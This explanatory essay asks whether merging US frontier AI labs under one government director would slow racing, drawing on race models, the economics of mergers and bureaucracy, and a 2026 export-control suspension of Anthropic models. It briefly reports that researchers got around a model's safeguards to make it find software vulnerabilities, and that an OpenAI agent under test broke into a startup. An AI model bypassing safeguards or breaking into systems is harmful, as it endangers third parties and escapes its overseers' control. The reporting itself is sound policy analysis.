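# Can one authority slow the rivalry among its own AI development teams?

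## What would a merged AI program be expected to slow down?

A merged AI program is a proposed government-led project that would absorb a country's leading AI developers. In the United States, those developers are private companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, which compete for customers, researchers and chips. Some supporters of a merger expect it to end that competition, so that development could go more slowly or carefully. Others want a merger because they expect one large project to go faster. Both groups are guessing how the companies' employees would behave under a common employer, particularly whether they would stop trying to beat each other.

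Suppose companies A, B and C are each building a new AI model, each with its own investors and data centers, and the government puts all three under one director. A *principal* is the person or body that sets the goals and pays for the work, and a *team* is a laboratory, bureau or division that does the development work for a principal. Before the merger, each company has its own principal, roughly its board and investors. Afterwards, the director is the principal, and A, B and C are three teams. The director gains *budget authority*, the power to decide how much money, computing power and staff each team receives, which nobody previously held over all three companies. With it, the director can try *pacing*, which means deliberately setting the speed of development, including pausing it.

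The *frontier* is the most capable set of AI systems at a given time, released or not. If B has finished a model that beats everything on the market but hasn't released it, that model is the frontier. *Racing* means going faster, or taking less care, than a team would choose if no rival could get ahead. Suppose A plans eight weeks of safety tests but cuts them to two after hearing that C is about to launch. If A would have kept all eight weeks without a rival, cutting the six weeks is racing. A company that rushes because its customers are waiting, or because its founders think the product will cure diseases, might rush just as much without rivals. That part of its speed isn't racing, and a merger that removed its rivals wouldn't reduce it.

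### Who wants a merger, and what for

Most of these proposals invoke the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, wondered aloud at a conference in Washington whether national security called for merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps Amazon. The country had not had "three Manhattan Projects, we had one," he said. Warner made the remark in passing and has since taken a different approach. In July 2026 his office, in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), listed "promoting competition and safety" among four legislative priorities, which presupposes that there are still competitors. Two days later his office described a bill that would require secure testing of the most advanced models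 before deployment.

The best-known version of the idea is in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The project is meant to protect against Chinese espionage, place what Aschenbrenner expects to be the most powerful weapon under a lawful chain of command, and beat authoritarian rivals. Aschenbrenner writes that whoever runs it will have "to build AGI, and to build it fast".

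In the same chapter, however, Aschenbrenner fears that competition could push every private laboratory to race through the most dangerous stretch of development. He suggests that the West might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which separate companies could do only by coordinating. One hard decision he imagines is whether to delay the next training run (the long computation that produces a new model) by three months because some safety measurements look ambiguous. His plan is therefore to go fast in general but keep the option to halt.

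The top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, to fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the secretary of defense assign the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority class for defense orders. The Commission referred to companies in the plural and did not ask any of them to merge. It proposed funding the competitors, though a reader who knows only the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" could easily think it proposed replacing them with one laboratory.

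Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, responded within days. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called the plan a "suicide race", arguing that a competitive race leaves no opportunity to work out how to control such a system. His objection is to the plan's goal, so it would apply equally to a program with one laboratory or ten.

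In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a gentler design, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. The hoped-for gains are legitimacy, security, safety and less misuse, rather than faster or slower AI development.

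In 2026 the discussion turned to public ownership. In March Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, remarked that it might be better if a government project built AGI, though David Cassel, who reported the remark in *Sam Altman wonders*, doubted that Altman thought it likely. In August the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They would split each company in two, running the research side like a national laboratory and the data centers like a water or power utility. Their plan is the only one discussed here that explicitly includes a cut in development work. Instead of "perpetually dueling training runs", the public owner would limit training resources according to cost and benefit. But the plan applies only if investors abandon the companies. It would also turn them into government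 *agencies*, in the plural, so the two laboratories might well remain separate, each with its own loyalties, even though the government funded both.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman made the autumn's bluntest case for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), then restated it in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) after readers mistook the first column for a bailout plan. Ackerman would take the companies without paying their owners. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. He calls this "a sovereignty question", by which he means who commands the technology. A government could take over the companies on those grounds and then order them to speed up.

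In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the free-market R Street Institute, Adam Thierer lists the usual purposes given for government control as safety, security, job protection and wealth-sharing. Safety could include slowing frontier development, but someone would have to specify that.

The politicians who most plainly want a slowdown have proposed regulation rather than a merger. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders (no connection with the essay by Schneier and Nathan Sanders) and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, as Joey Cappelletti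 reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A government can order three companies to stop without first buying them, so anyone who recommends a merger to slow development has to explain what it adds to such an order.

As of December 2026, the United States has no merged AI program. The nearest in name is President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026) describes it as a task force for coordinating federal efforts, and *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) puts its membership at four. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), while Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails in the next Congress,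 according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026).

### Less racing at home, and a caveat

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful treatment of how a merger would affect competition. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson call it a rough research note and ask for feedback.

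They argue that when several projects exist, each has a reason to develop capabilities before its competitors do, and that this reason can be strong enough to make a project neglect safety. Merging the Western projects into one would remove the domestic competition. In the example, C could launch nothing without the director's consent, so A would no longer cut its tests from eight weeks to two because of an imminent launch by C.

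Hadshar and Davidson then argue that the effect is smaller than it first appears, partly because the alternative to a merger need not be today's unregulated scramble. Regulation could temper racing among separate companies. Belfield describes a possible system in which companies first notify the government before a frontier training run, later must submit a risk assessment, and in time may need a regulator's approval for each run. A company that refused could not accumulate the advanced chips it needs. If A, B and C were already subject to such rules, a merger would reduce racing by less.

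Competition can also push companies toward more care, which Forethought calls a race to the top. Rivals look for flaws in each other's systems. They publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors, and they build safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would weaken these habits along with the bad ones. Today B gains by showing that C's model gives dangerous advice, but under a common director, B's researchers may embarrass their own employer by showing the same thing.

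Hadshar and Davidson state the remaining qualification in one sentence: "There could still be some racing between teams within a single project." They do not elaborate or estimate how much racing there would be. They conclude that a merger would reduce domestic racing, though perhaps only modestly. They tentatively think that centralization as a whole is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

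In the earlier example of a director with three teams, the program can afford one very large training run next year, and A, B and C each have a design for it. The winner gets the chips, the attention of the White House and the pick of new recruits. B's leaders therefore have a reason to show impressive results before C does, and to skimp on tests that would delay them. This is racing as defined above. The merger leaves the motive in place, but B cannot start the large run unless the director agrees, and the case for a merger as a brake depends on that control.

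A director could also dissolve the three teams and mix their staff, which would blur the old company lines. But a project whose leaders hope to spend trillions of dollars will have divisions, and several of the proposals would keep the companies themselves. Aschenbrenner expects something less than literal nationalization, perhaps a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which remain competitors while working for the same customer.

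### What "slower" can mean

People who say that a merged program would be slower may mean different things. They may mean that it would put less total *effort* into frontier AI, counted in money, chips and researchers' hours. They may mean that each unit of effort would yield less *progress*, because approvals take longer or good ideas never get approved. Or they may mean that the program would be more willing to *stop* for checks when something looked wrong. A merger can increase some of these while reducing others.

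Public money could raise a merged program's effort well above what investors would fund, as Aschenbrenner expects, or a thrifty owner could cut it, as Schneier and Sanders want. Progress per unit of effort is just as uncertain. Three companies that each train a similar model repeat much of the same work, so sharing results and pooling computing power should make their effort more productive. But Forethought argues that a centralized project would probably be more bureaucratic and that fewer projects could mean less innovation. A single director could pause without fear of a domestic rival, although a pause might be harder to defend in public if the program was founded to beat China.

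Some arithmetic makes the conflict visible. Let the yearly advance of the frontier be

advance = effort × progress per unit of effort × share of the year in which work is going on.

If each of the three companies puts in 100 units of effort a year, makes 1 unit of progress per unit of effort, and never stops, the advance is 300. The other rows show different kinds of mergers. All the numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between rows matter.

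| Arrangement | Effort | Progress per unit | Months stopped | Advance in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate companies | 300 | 1.0 | 0 | 300 |
| Smaller budget, shared work, long checks | 240 | 1.5 | 3 | 270 |
| Smaller budget, shared work, short checks | 240 | 1.5 | 1 | 330 |
| Crash program with heavy bureaucracy | 600 | 0.8 | 0 | 480 |
| Same budget with heavy bureaucracy | 300 | 0.8 | 0 | 240 |

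In the two rows with a smaller budget, the director cuts effort by a fifth, but the program still advances faster than the companies did whenever work is under way, because the teams no longer repeat one another's experiments. Its yearly progress matches the companies' if work stops for two months a year. If work stops for less time than that, the merger has sped up the frontier, even though the budget fell and the program pauses more than the companies ever did. The crash program makes less progress per dollar than the companies but advances 60 percent faster because it has twice the resources.

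The slowest arrangement in the table adds only paperwork. It has no more checks than the separate companies had, so someone who wanted a merger for safety would gain time but no plan for using it. The program that stops for three months a year moves faster, but it is the only one in the table that sets aside a long period to find out whether its systems are safe.

The timing of a pause also matters. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause is most valuable between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of superintelligence, when safety work would be most useful. They add that a country which speeds up early may build a lead large enough to let it pause later. On that view, a merged program could move faster than separate teams for years and still be the better way to slow AI development, provided that it did slow down at the end. Its average speed per year would not show this.

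Outsiders might think a merged program had slowed down when it hadn't. With no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, it could release fewer of them while its unreleased models kept improving as fast as before.

Rivalry between the teams could disturb every term in the formula. A and C may each press the director for more chips, which raises effort. B may keep a useful technique from the others, which lowers progress per unit. The stoppages are the most vulnerable. If B's managers expect to lose next year's large run to C after a failed check, they have a reason to make the check easy to pass, and then the three months in the table provide less safety than the director thinks.

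## Why might one budget authority hold teams back when a market cannot?

A company that stops to check its work releases its product later and, while it waits, loses customers and recruits to companies that kept working. Suppose company A finds something odd in a new model and thinks three months of tests would explain it. The delay alone would cost A 5 (the unit could be hundreds of millions of dollars), and A would lose another 30 in business to its rivals, B and C. A will run the tests only if it values the answer at more than 35. A director who owned all three teams would still have the 30, in the accounts of B and C, so the same tests would cost the director only 5.

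This is the main argument for pacing by one budget authority. Even a director who is exactly as greedy as A's chief executive, and exactly as worried about accidents, will order the tests more often.

A's sacrifice may also make things worse, because C, which tests less, could then finish first. A could propose that all three companies wait together, but each would gain by quietly carrying on, and none of them can see inside the others' data centers. Nobody in a market can order all three to wait or reassign their chips and staff, but the director can do both. If only A's model looks suspicious, the director can stop A alone, lend its idle chips to B, send C's best testers over to help, and keep A's researchers on salary with a place in the next large run.

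### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a game in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

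The number μ measures how much capability matters. When μ is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually larger than the advantage any team could gain by dropping its precautions, so recklessness rarely changes which team wins. When μ is small, a mediocre team can win by being careless.

*Enmity*, written e, is how much a team loses when another team succeeds first. A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0 and another team's success as 1 − e. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

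Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team considers trimming its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than watching a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then

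risk = 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and 0 otherwise.

With μ = 1 and five teams, the risk is 0.80 at e = 1 and 0.60 at e = 0.5. At e = 0.2 it is zero, because the teams care so little about who wins that none of them cuts safety precautions. These figures show how strongly the risk depends on enmity (e), but they aren't forecasts for real AI projects, since nobody has measured μ or e.

Teams in a merged program would probably know a good deal about each other, since they would report to the same director and might share a computing cluster. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which every team knows every team's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level Δ below the leader's, and would then own an AI that works with probability s − Δ. If it holds back instead, it gets s(1 − e) from the leader's success.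 These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can afford that much safety and no more, up to the maximum of 1. Averaging over all the leads that chance might produce gives, when μ is at least e,

risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

For five teams and μ = 1, the risk is now about 0.83 at e = 1, 0.67 at e = 0.5 and 0.39 at e = 0.2. The friendliest teams have lost the most. At e = 0.2, a leader takes every precaution when ahead by 0.2, but only half of them when ahead by 0.1. With five teams, the top two are within 0.2 of each other about two-thirds of the time.

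In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The table shows all three cases, with the middle column calculated from the paper's formula for the intermediate one.

| Enmity (five teams, μ = 1) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

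### What a merger changes in the model

Armstrong and colleagues write that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge, and elsewhere they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. When they discuss the number of teams, they count a merged group as one. If five companies really became one team, n would be 1. With no rivals to beat, the team would take every precaution and the risk would be zero.

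A merger that leaves five teams working under one director can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much it reduces enmity between them. Five separate companies with enmity at e = 1, which know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, face a risk of 0.80. If the merger makes all their capabilities known and changes nothing else, the risk rises to 0.83. If it also halves enmity, the risk falls to 0.67. Enmity has to drop to about 0.83 just to offset the effect of the shared information. If the director closes three of the teams but enmity between the remaining two stays at 1, the risk is also 0.67.

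The effect of a merger also depends on how much the teams already know. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Companies now publish benchmark scores and study each other's releases, so they are probably already closer to the right-hand columns of the table. If so, a merger would spread less new information and do less harm as a result. At the lower levels of enmity, openness even helps compared with each team knowing only its own strength.

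*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, gives another reason to doubt that openness is dangerous. In the original model, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. The draft models a race between two teams in which luck also affects who wins. When luck matters enough, it is often safer for both teams' capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own, because teams that find out they are far apart compete less hard. The earlier warning about public information holds only when small leads are decisive.

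A director has some control over how much a small lead matters. Giving next year's entire supply of chips to whichever team is slightly ahead would recreate the original race inside the program. Splitting the chips more evenly would give teams less reason to skip a test to gain a small lead. Prizes and promotions could have the same effect. Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the losers' systems can do harm as well, the risk rises, partly because trailing teams are less careful and partly because each team relies on the others' precautions. That would apply to a program where several teams run powerful unreleased models.

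The best argument for a single authority, however, is that it could overrule its teams. The model leaves this out, because each team chooses its own level of precaution, s. A director who could see how careful each team was being could order all of them to take every precaution, and the risk would be zero whatever they felt about each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest something similar, that better coordination might let teams agree to leave the equilibrium. So a merger could reduce the risk without making the teams friendlier, provided the director can tell a thorough test from a token one.

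These results don't show how fast the frontier would move, because the model measures care but not time. In it, some team always builds the AI, no team can pause or raise its budget, and the score determines who is first but not when. Precautions hold a team back relative to its rivals, but a more careful race would not necessarily take longer, because a program could double its computing power and be both more careful and faster.

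### Research races and mergers in economics

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled how competition affects the date of an innovation when only the first firm to introduce it gets the reward. Spending more on research makes an early success more likely. Loury found that when more firms enter, each spends less because it is more likely to lose. The innovation still arrives sooner on average, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower spending by each one. Loury also concluded that, where research has increasing returns at first, free entry brings in more firms than would be best for society.

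Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed one assumption and reversed the result about each firm's spending. Loury's firms commit their research money at the start. Lee and Wilde's pay a fixed cost to enter and then keep paying until somebody wins. A firm's expected profit is

(Vh − x)/(a + h + r) − F,

where V is the value of the prize, x is the firm's rate of spending, h is the rate of success which that spending buys, a is the combined success rate of its rivals, r is the interest rate and F is the entry cost. A larger a means that the race will probably end sooner, so the firm expects to pay x for a shorter time, and it can afford to spend faster. More rivalry therefore raises each firm's spending.

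An AI company commits to spending on data centers years ahead, as in Loury's model, and pays salaries and electricity as it goes, as in Lee and Wilde's. The two models differ on whether B would work harder or less hard if C disappeared, but in both, the innovation comes later when there are fewer independent racers, other things equal.

But a merger doesn't leave other things equal, because a common owner values each team's effort differently than a separate owner would. The earlier arithmetic about tests also applies to research budgets. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and A can spend 10 to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, 15 of which come from B's and C's chances. As a separate company, A expects to gain 20, so it spends the money. A common owner of all three refuses, because 15 of that 20 would come from its other teams, leaving an expected gain of only 5.

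*A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017) models competing firms with research labs. After two firms merge, the owner keeps both labs but cuts their research effort, because a success in one lab reduces what the other could earn. Firms outside the merger increase their effort in response, but total innovation still tends to fall, which supports the idea that a merger could slow AI development.

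Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation*, used the same model to show that a merger can speed up innovation, because the owner doesn't have to fund both labs equally. If two labs each have a budget of 50 and an even chance of success, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, but both succeed 25% of the time, and the second success is wasted. If one lab with the whole budget of 100 would succeed 80% of the time, the owner can make the innovation more likely by closing the other. If it would succeed only 60% of the time, the owner should keep both. Denicolò and Polo found that mergers are more likely to raise innovation when the innovation is very valuable and when the returns to extra research spending diminish slowly.

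Both conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI. The prize is enormous, and companies keep paying for larger training runs, presumably because they expect more computing power to keep producing better models. A director who combined three medium-sized runs into one very large one could advance the frontier faster than the companies did, on the same total budget.

The slowdown in Federico, Langus and Valletti's model is also weaker under a government than under a private owner. A company holds one lab back to protect another's profits, but a government that wants an AI system for national defense has no such profits to protect and may welcome two successes. Developers in other countries would also remain outside the merger, and in the model outsiders speed up.

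### Could a regulator pace separate companies?

If a rule forces B and C to run the same three months of tests as A, they can't take A's customers while it waits. The tests then cost A 5 instead of 35, the same as under a common owner. Belfield's proposed approvals for training runs would work roughly this way. A general, compulsory rule gives much of the benefit of a merger while letting the companies stay separate.

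The United States had a rough test of government control over separate companies in June 2026. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), and the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no way to stop a release.

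On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios that the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

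On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals without a license. The order applied anywhere in the world, including to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

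Lutnick relied for his authority on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers technology as well as physical goods. He used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a license for some export. The legal basis was uncertain. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also doubted that foreign use of Fable 5 was an export, because a customer who types in a question receives an answer, not the model itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

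Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counted 18 days offline. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic dated Fable 5's return to users to July 1.

The order stopped the use of two Anthropic models, but development largely continued. Lutnick's letter covered exports and transfers of those models and didn't require Anthropic to stop training new ones. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests) to counter the technique in Amazon's report. On June 30 it released another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) described as cheaper and less risky than the restricted ones. The two suspended models still existed,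 so the order didn't undo any progress at the frontier.

The order did restrict development work in one way. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explained that Anthropic had to keep its foreign employees away from both models, and the Financial Times reported that this banned them from working on the company's most advanced systems. That could matter a great deal, because roughly 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, by an estimate that Just Security cites. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that if the government applied the same rule to every laboratory, it might become illegal to develop frontier models at all. The restriction covered one company for eighteen days, which was too little to show how much a lasting ban would slow the work.

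Other companies felt the pressure too. O'Brien reported that on June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. It did so at the administration's request, but objected that such a process shouldn't become permanent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global (2026) also reported that Kessler admitted the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law didn't require.

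So a government that owns no AI company can take a leading model off the market within hours, which is strong evidence against the claim that only a merger would let the state slow AI development. But the June order was a poor example of pacing because it applied to one company while its competitors' products stayed on sale. This is the situation in which testing makes A lose 35 when it should lose only 5. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to resist, and the administration says it did. Anthropic also said that less capable public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had judged all models by the same standard, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from Representative Sam Liccardo's office.

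A better law could fix some of this. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, using the same process for every developer and with remedies short of a complete shutdown. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure. House members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July after an OpenAI agent under test broke into a technology startup, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports. A law meant to slow the frontier itself would also have to cover training and unreleased models, perhaps by controlling computing power.

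A merger has an advantage over even a well-designed regulator when only one developer's model shows a warning sign. Suppose that developer is A. If the regulator stops A alone, A loses 30 to its rivals and has a strong motive to hide the next warning. The regulator could instead stop B and C too, though their models look fine. It could in principle make B and C compensate A, but it would have to work out the sum and defend it in court. After a merger, a director can stop A and quickly make up its loss from the common budget. If A's managers trust the director to do this, they have less reason to hide what they find.

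The director still has to learn about the warning sign from A's managers. They know how serious it is, how long the tests need to take and how many chips the team could really do without, but they will report this while asking for next year's budget.

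## Would teams that seek bigger budgets outgrow the authority's control?

*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) presents a theory of the conflict between government agencies and the sponsors who fund them. Niskanen assumed that an agency's head seeks the largest budget the sponsor will grant, because pay, power, reputation and the freedom to change things all tend to grow with it. Economists call such an agency *budget-maximizing*. Niskanen thought the assumption fitted idealists too, since an official who wants to do more good usually needs more money. If the heads of teams A, B and C behave this way, the director could control the whole budget and still pay for more AI development than the director wanted.

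### An offer the director can't check

Niskanen's bureau doesn't sell its output one unit at a time. It offers a year's work for a year's budget, and the sponsor can take the package or get nothing. In the version of the model given by Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, the sponsor values an output of Q at

value = aQ − bQ²

and the bureau needs at least

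cost = cQ + dQ²

to produce it. Each extra unit is worth less to the sponsor than the one before, at a rate set by b, and costs more to produce, at a rate set by d. The bureau knows both formulas, but the sponsor knows only the first.

Let Q be the number of large training runs that a team carries out in a year, with a = 200, b = 1, c = 100 and d = 0.25 (all invented numbers). A director who knew the costs would order 40 runs, which would be worth 6,400 and cost 4,400, leaving a surplus of 2,000. The team instead offers 80 runs for 9,600. That is exactly what they are worth to the director, who does no worse by accepting than by having no runs. The team gets more than twice the budget, but the second 40 runs cost 2,000 more than they are worth, which uses up the surplus. The last run costs about 140 and is worth about 40.

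An auditor wouldn't find any waste, because 80 runs do cost 9,600. The team can spend every dollar carefully and still do twice as much as the director would have chosen.

If training gets cheaper and c falls from 100 to 50, the director's ideal rises from 40 runs to 60, and the team's offer rises from 80 to 100. The team offers no more than 100 because the director would pay nothing extra for another run. The budget is 10,000 but the true cost is 7,500, so the team has 2,500 to waste and no reason to reveal it. If c stays at 100 but news of a Chinese breakthrough raises a to 240, the director's ideal rises from 40 runs to 56, and the team's offer rises from 80 to 112.

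Niskanen therefore expected bureau heads to spend much of their time promoting demand for their work, for instance by citing a military "requirement" that the country must meet at any cost. Their suppliers would help, because they can gain from larger orders. In the original example, if extra runs cost more because chipmakers raise their prices as orders grow, the chipmakers' surplus rises from 200 at 40 runs to 800 at 80.

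The model is also an argument against merging the companies, because the director could no longer compare quotes from three separate teams. Niskanen complained that reformers' enthusiasm for consolidating similar bureaus seemed "diabolically designed" to reduce competition and make bureaus less efficient, with larger budgets as a side effect.

A merged program could exceed its director's target and still develop AI more slowly than today's companies do. For example, its teams might do 80 runs when the director wants 40, but three racing companies might already be doing 100 between them.

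### How the director could bargain

Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, traced Niskanen's result to the assumption that a bureau can charge its sponsor the most the sponsor would pay for each unit. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. The package of 80 runs has this effect, because the director in effect pays almost 200 for the first run and only about 40 for the last.

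The director can prevent this by insisting on one price for every run, an idea that Conybeare takes from the economist Earl Thompson. If the team proposes 80 runs, the director offers 40 for each, which is what the last one is worth. The total of 3,200 covers only a third of the cost. The team has to cut its proposal to about 44 runs, where the director's price of 111 just covers the average cost. The director doesn't need to know the team's costs to do this.

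In Miller and Moe's model, the director buys the same 44 runs if it announces how many it would buy at each price. If it keeps this secret and makes the team quote a price first, it buys 40, its ideal number. A team that doesn't know what the director would pay can't tell whether an inflated quote will raise its budget or lose it the work, so its best choice is to report its true average costs.

Congress has bought some weapons at a price per unit. Miller and Moe mention the Harrier jet, which a committee could have ordered in any number at $4.6 million each. Training runs are less uniform than jets. A director could pay by the chip-hour, but then a team would have a reason to claim that each run needs more hours. In a program founded to beat China, the director would also find it difficult to hide from the teams how much AGI is worth to the government, because they would hear about it if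 the director told Congress that AGI is worth trillions of dollars.

The director in turn has to get money from a legislature, and Miller and Moe show that it matters who sits on the overseeing committee. If its members value the work far more than the average legislator does, and the legislature's swing voters value it an average amount, output returns to 80 however the committee bargains. If enthusiasm is so concentrated that the swing voters value the work only half as much as the average legislator, the legislature approves no runs. Miller and Moe conclude that the legislature's choices about oversight largely decide how big a bureau grows.

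### Officials who want something else

A manager might prefer *slack*, the part of a budget left over after paying for the output. Migué and Bélanger (1974), in *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion*, made slack the manager's goal. Conybeare explains that a manager who showed the money as a surplus would probably lose it to the sponsor, so the manager spends it on things like extra staff, shorter hours and perks. With the same all-or-nothing offer as before, a team that wants slack would do 40 runs and charge 6,400 for them.

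| How the bargain works | Runs | Budget | True cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director knows the costs | 40 | 4,400 | 4,400 |
| Package offer from a budget-maximizing team | 80 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| Package offer from a team that wants slack | 40 | 6,400 | 4,400 |
| One price per run, director's demand announced | 44.4 | 4,938 | 4,938 |
| One price per run, director's demand secret | 40 | 4,400 | 4,400 |

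The team that wants slack costs the director 2,000 more than it should but does exactly as much training as the director would choose. Whether its frontier work also stays at the right level depends on what it buys with the 2,000. Offices and long lunches wouldn't speed up AI development. Spare chips might, if researchers used them for experiments the director hadn't approved.

In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials would rather shape their bureau into a small, elite office with interesting work, close to the center of power, than seek a large budget. They would hand routine operations, with their large staffs and frequent problems, to other agencies or contractors. A bigger budget also benefits everyone in a bureau, including those who did nothing to win it, so each official has more reason to pursue a better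 job than to fight for the bureau's growth.

Frontier AI research fits Dunleavy's description of attractive work unusually well. The head of team B might gladly give up running data centers and customer support to lead 200 researchers on a secret model. That would shrink the team's budget and staff but keep its best people on frontier research.

### Do real bureaus behave this way?

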